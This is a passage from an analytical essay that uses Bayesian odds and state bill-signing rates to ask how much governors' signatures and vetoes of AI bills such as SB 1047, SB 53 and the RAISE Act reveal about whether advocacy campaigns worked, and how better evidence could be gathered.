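A veto is much more informative under the same assumptions. Governors veto 15% of bills without an effective campaign and 5% with one, so a veto multiplies the odds that the campaign was effective by 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one-third. The person who started at 50% would drop to 25%.

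Real signing rates can replace the example's invented 85%. Like the example, the table assumes that an effective campaign prevents two-thirds of vetoes, so in every row a veto still cuts the odds that the campaign is effective to a third of what they were.

| Baseline | Signed anyway | Signed with an effective campaign | A signature multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024–2026 | 86.8% | 95.6% | 1.10 |
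| California, 2026 alone | 89.7% | 96.6% | 1.08 |
| New York, 2025 | 83.6% | 94.5% | 1.13 |
| New York, 2025, signed without changes | 73.4% | 91.1% | 1.24 |
| Illinois, 2025 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.005 |

Pritzker signs nearly every bill, so his signature on SB 315 provides almost no evidence about the effect of campaigns. In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act could have learned more from a signature without changes than from an ordinary one, because a signature without changes is harder to get.

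These averages come mostly from bills that few people noticed, though, and a bill that splits the governor's allies is less likely than most to be signed. Polymarket traders gave SB 1047 a 20% chance of being signed while Newsom was deciding. If that was right, and an effective campaign would have raised the chance to 30%, then the veto multiplies the odds that the campaign was effective by 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.88. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the campaign was effective would lower that only to 47%. A signature would have been more informative, multiplying the odds by 1.5.

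The assumed baseline signing rate can change the conclusion drawn from all four bills. Suppose the signatures on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 and the veto of SB 1047 are four independent tests of the same kind of campaign. A person who began at 50% ends at 29% if every bill is given an average signing rate, but at 52% if the 20% estimate is used for SB 1047. If the RAISE Act counts as a failure, because supporters had asked Hochul not to weaken it, the figure drops to 24%.

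Both kinds of baseline are imperfect. The signing rate is meant to show what governors do without a campaign, but many of the bills in the state totals had campaigns behind them. The Polymarket price has a similar problem, because people betting on SB 1047 already knew about the calls and letters. The four cases also aren't independent, since Newsom's signing of SB 53 gave Hochul a text to copy. The calculations still show that four decisions can't support a confident answer in either direction.

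### What would better evidence look like?

Randomising across hundreds of bills would be the most convincing test, but a cheaper approach is to follow bills that legislatures pass again. When a legislature sends the same governor nearly the same bill two years in a row, a researcher can check whether a larger campaign the second time changed the decision. Newsom's six repeat vetoes and Hochul's repeated rejections of the utility bills are a start, but a fair study would also need to include the returning bills that governors signed. It would also have to account for changes in the state budget, because governors often cite cost.

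Forecasts could supply a better baseline for prominent bills. Before each campaign, its organisers could ask independent forecasters how likely the governor would be to sign the bill with and without the campaign. If the organisers recorded both estimates for every bill they worked on, they could later check whether governors signed more often than the no-campaign estimates implied. They would need to publish the failures too, because otherwise outsiders would see mostly the signed bills, which organisers have more reason to publicise.

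The governor's office records could help with individual cases. If a deputy's recommendation was dated before the calls started and differed from the governor's final decision, it would at least show that something changed during the campaign. A meeting log might then show who else attended meetings that week. Researchers could start with California's older bill files, comparing the agencies' recommendations with the letters past governors received and the decisions they made.
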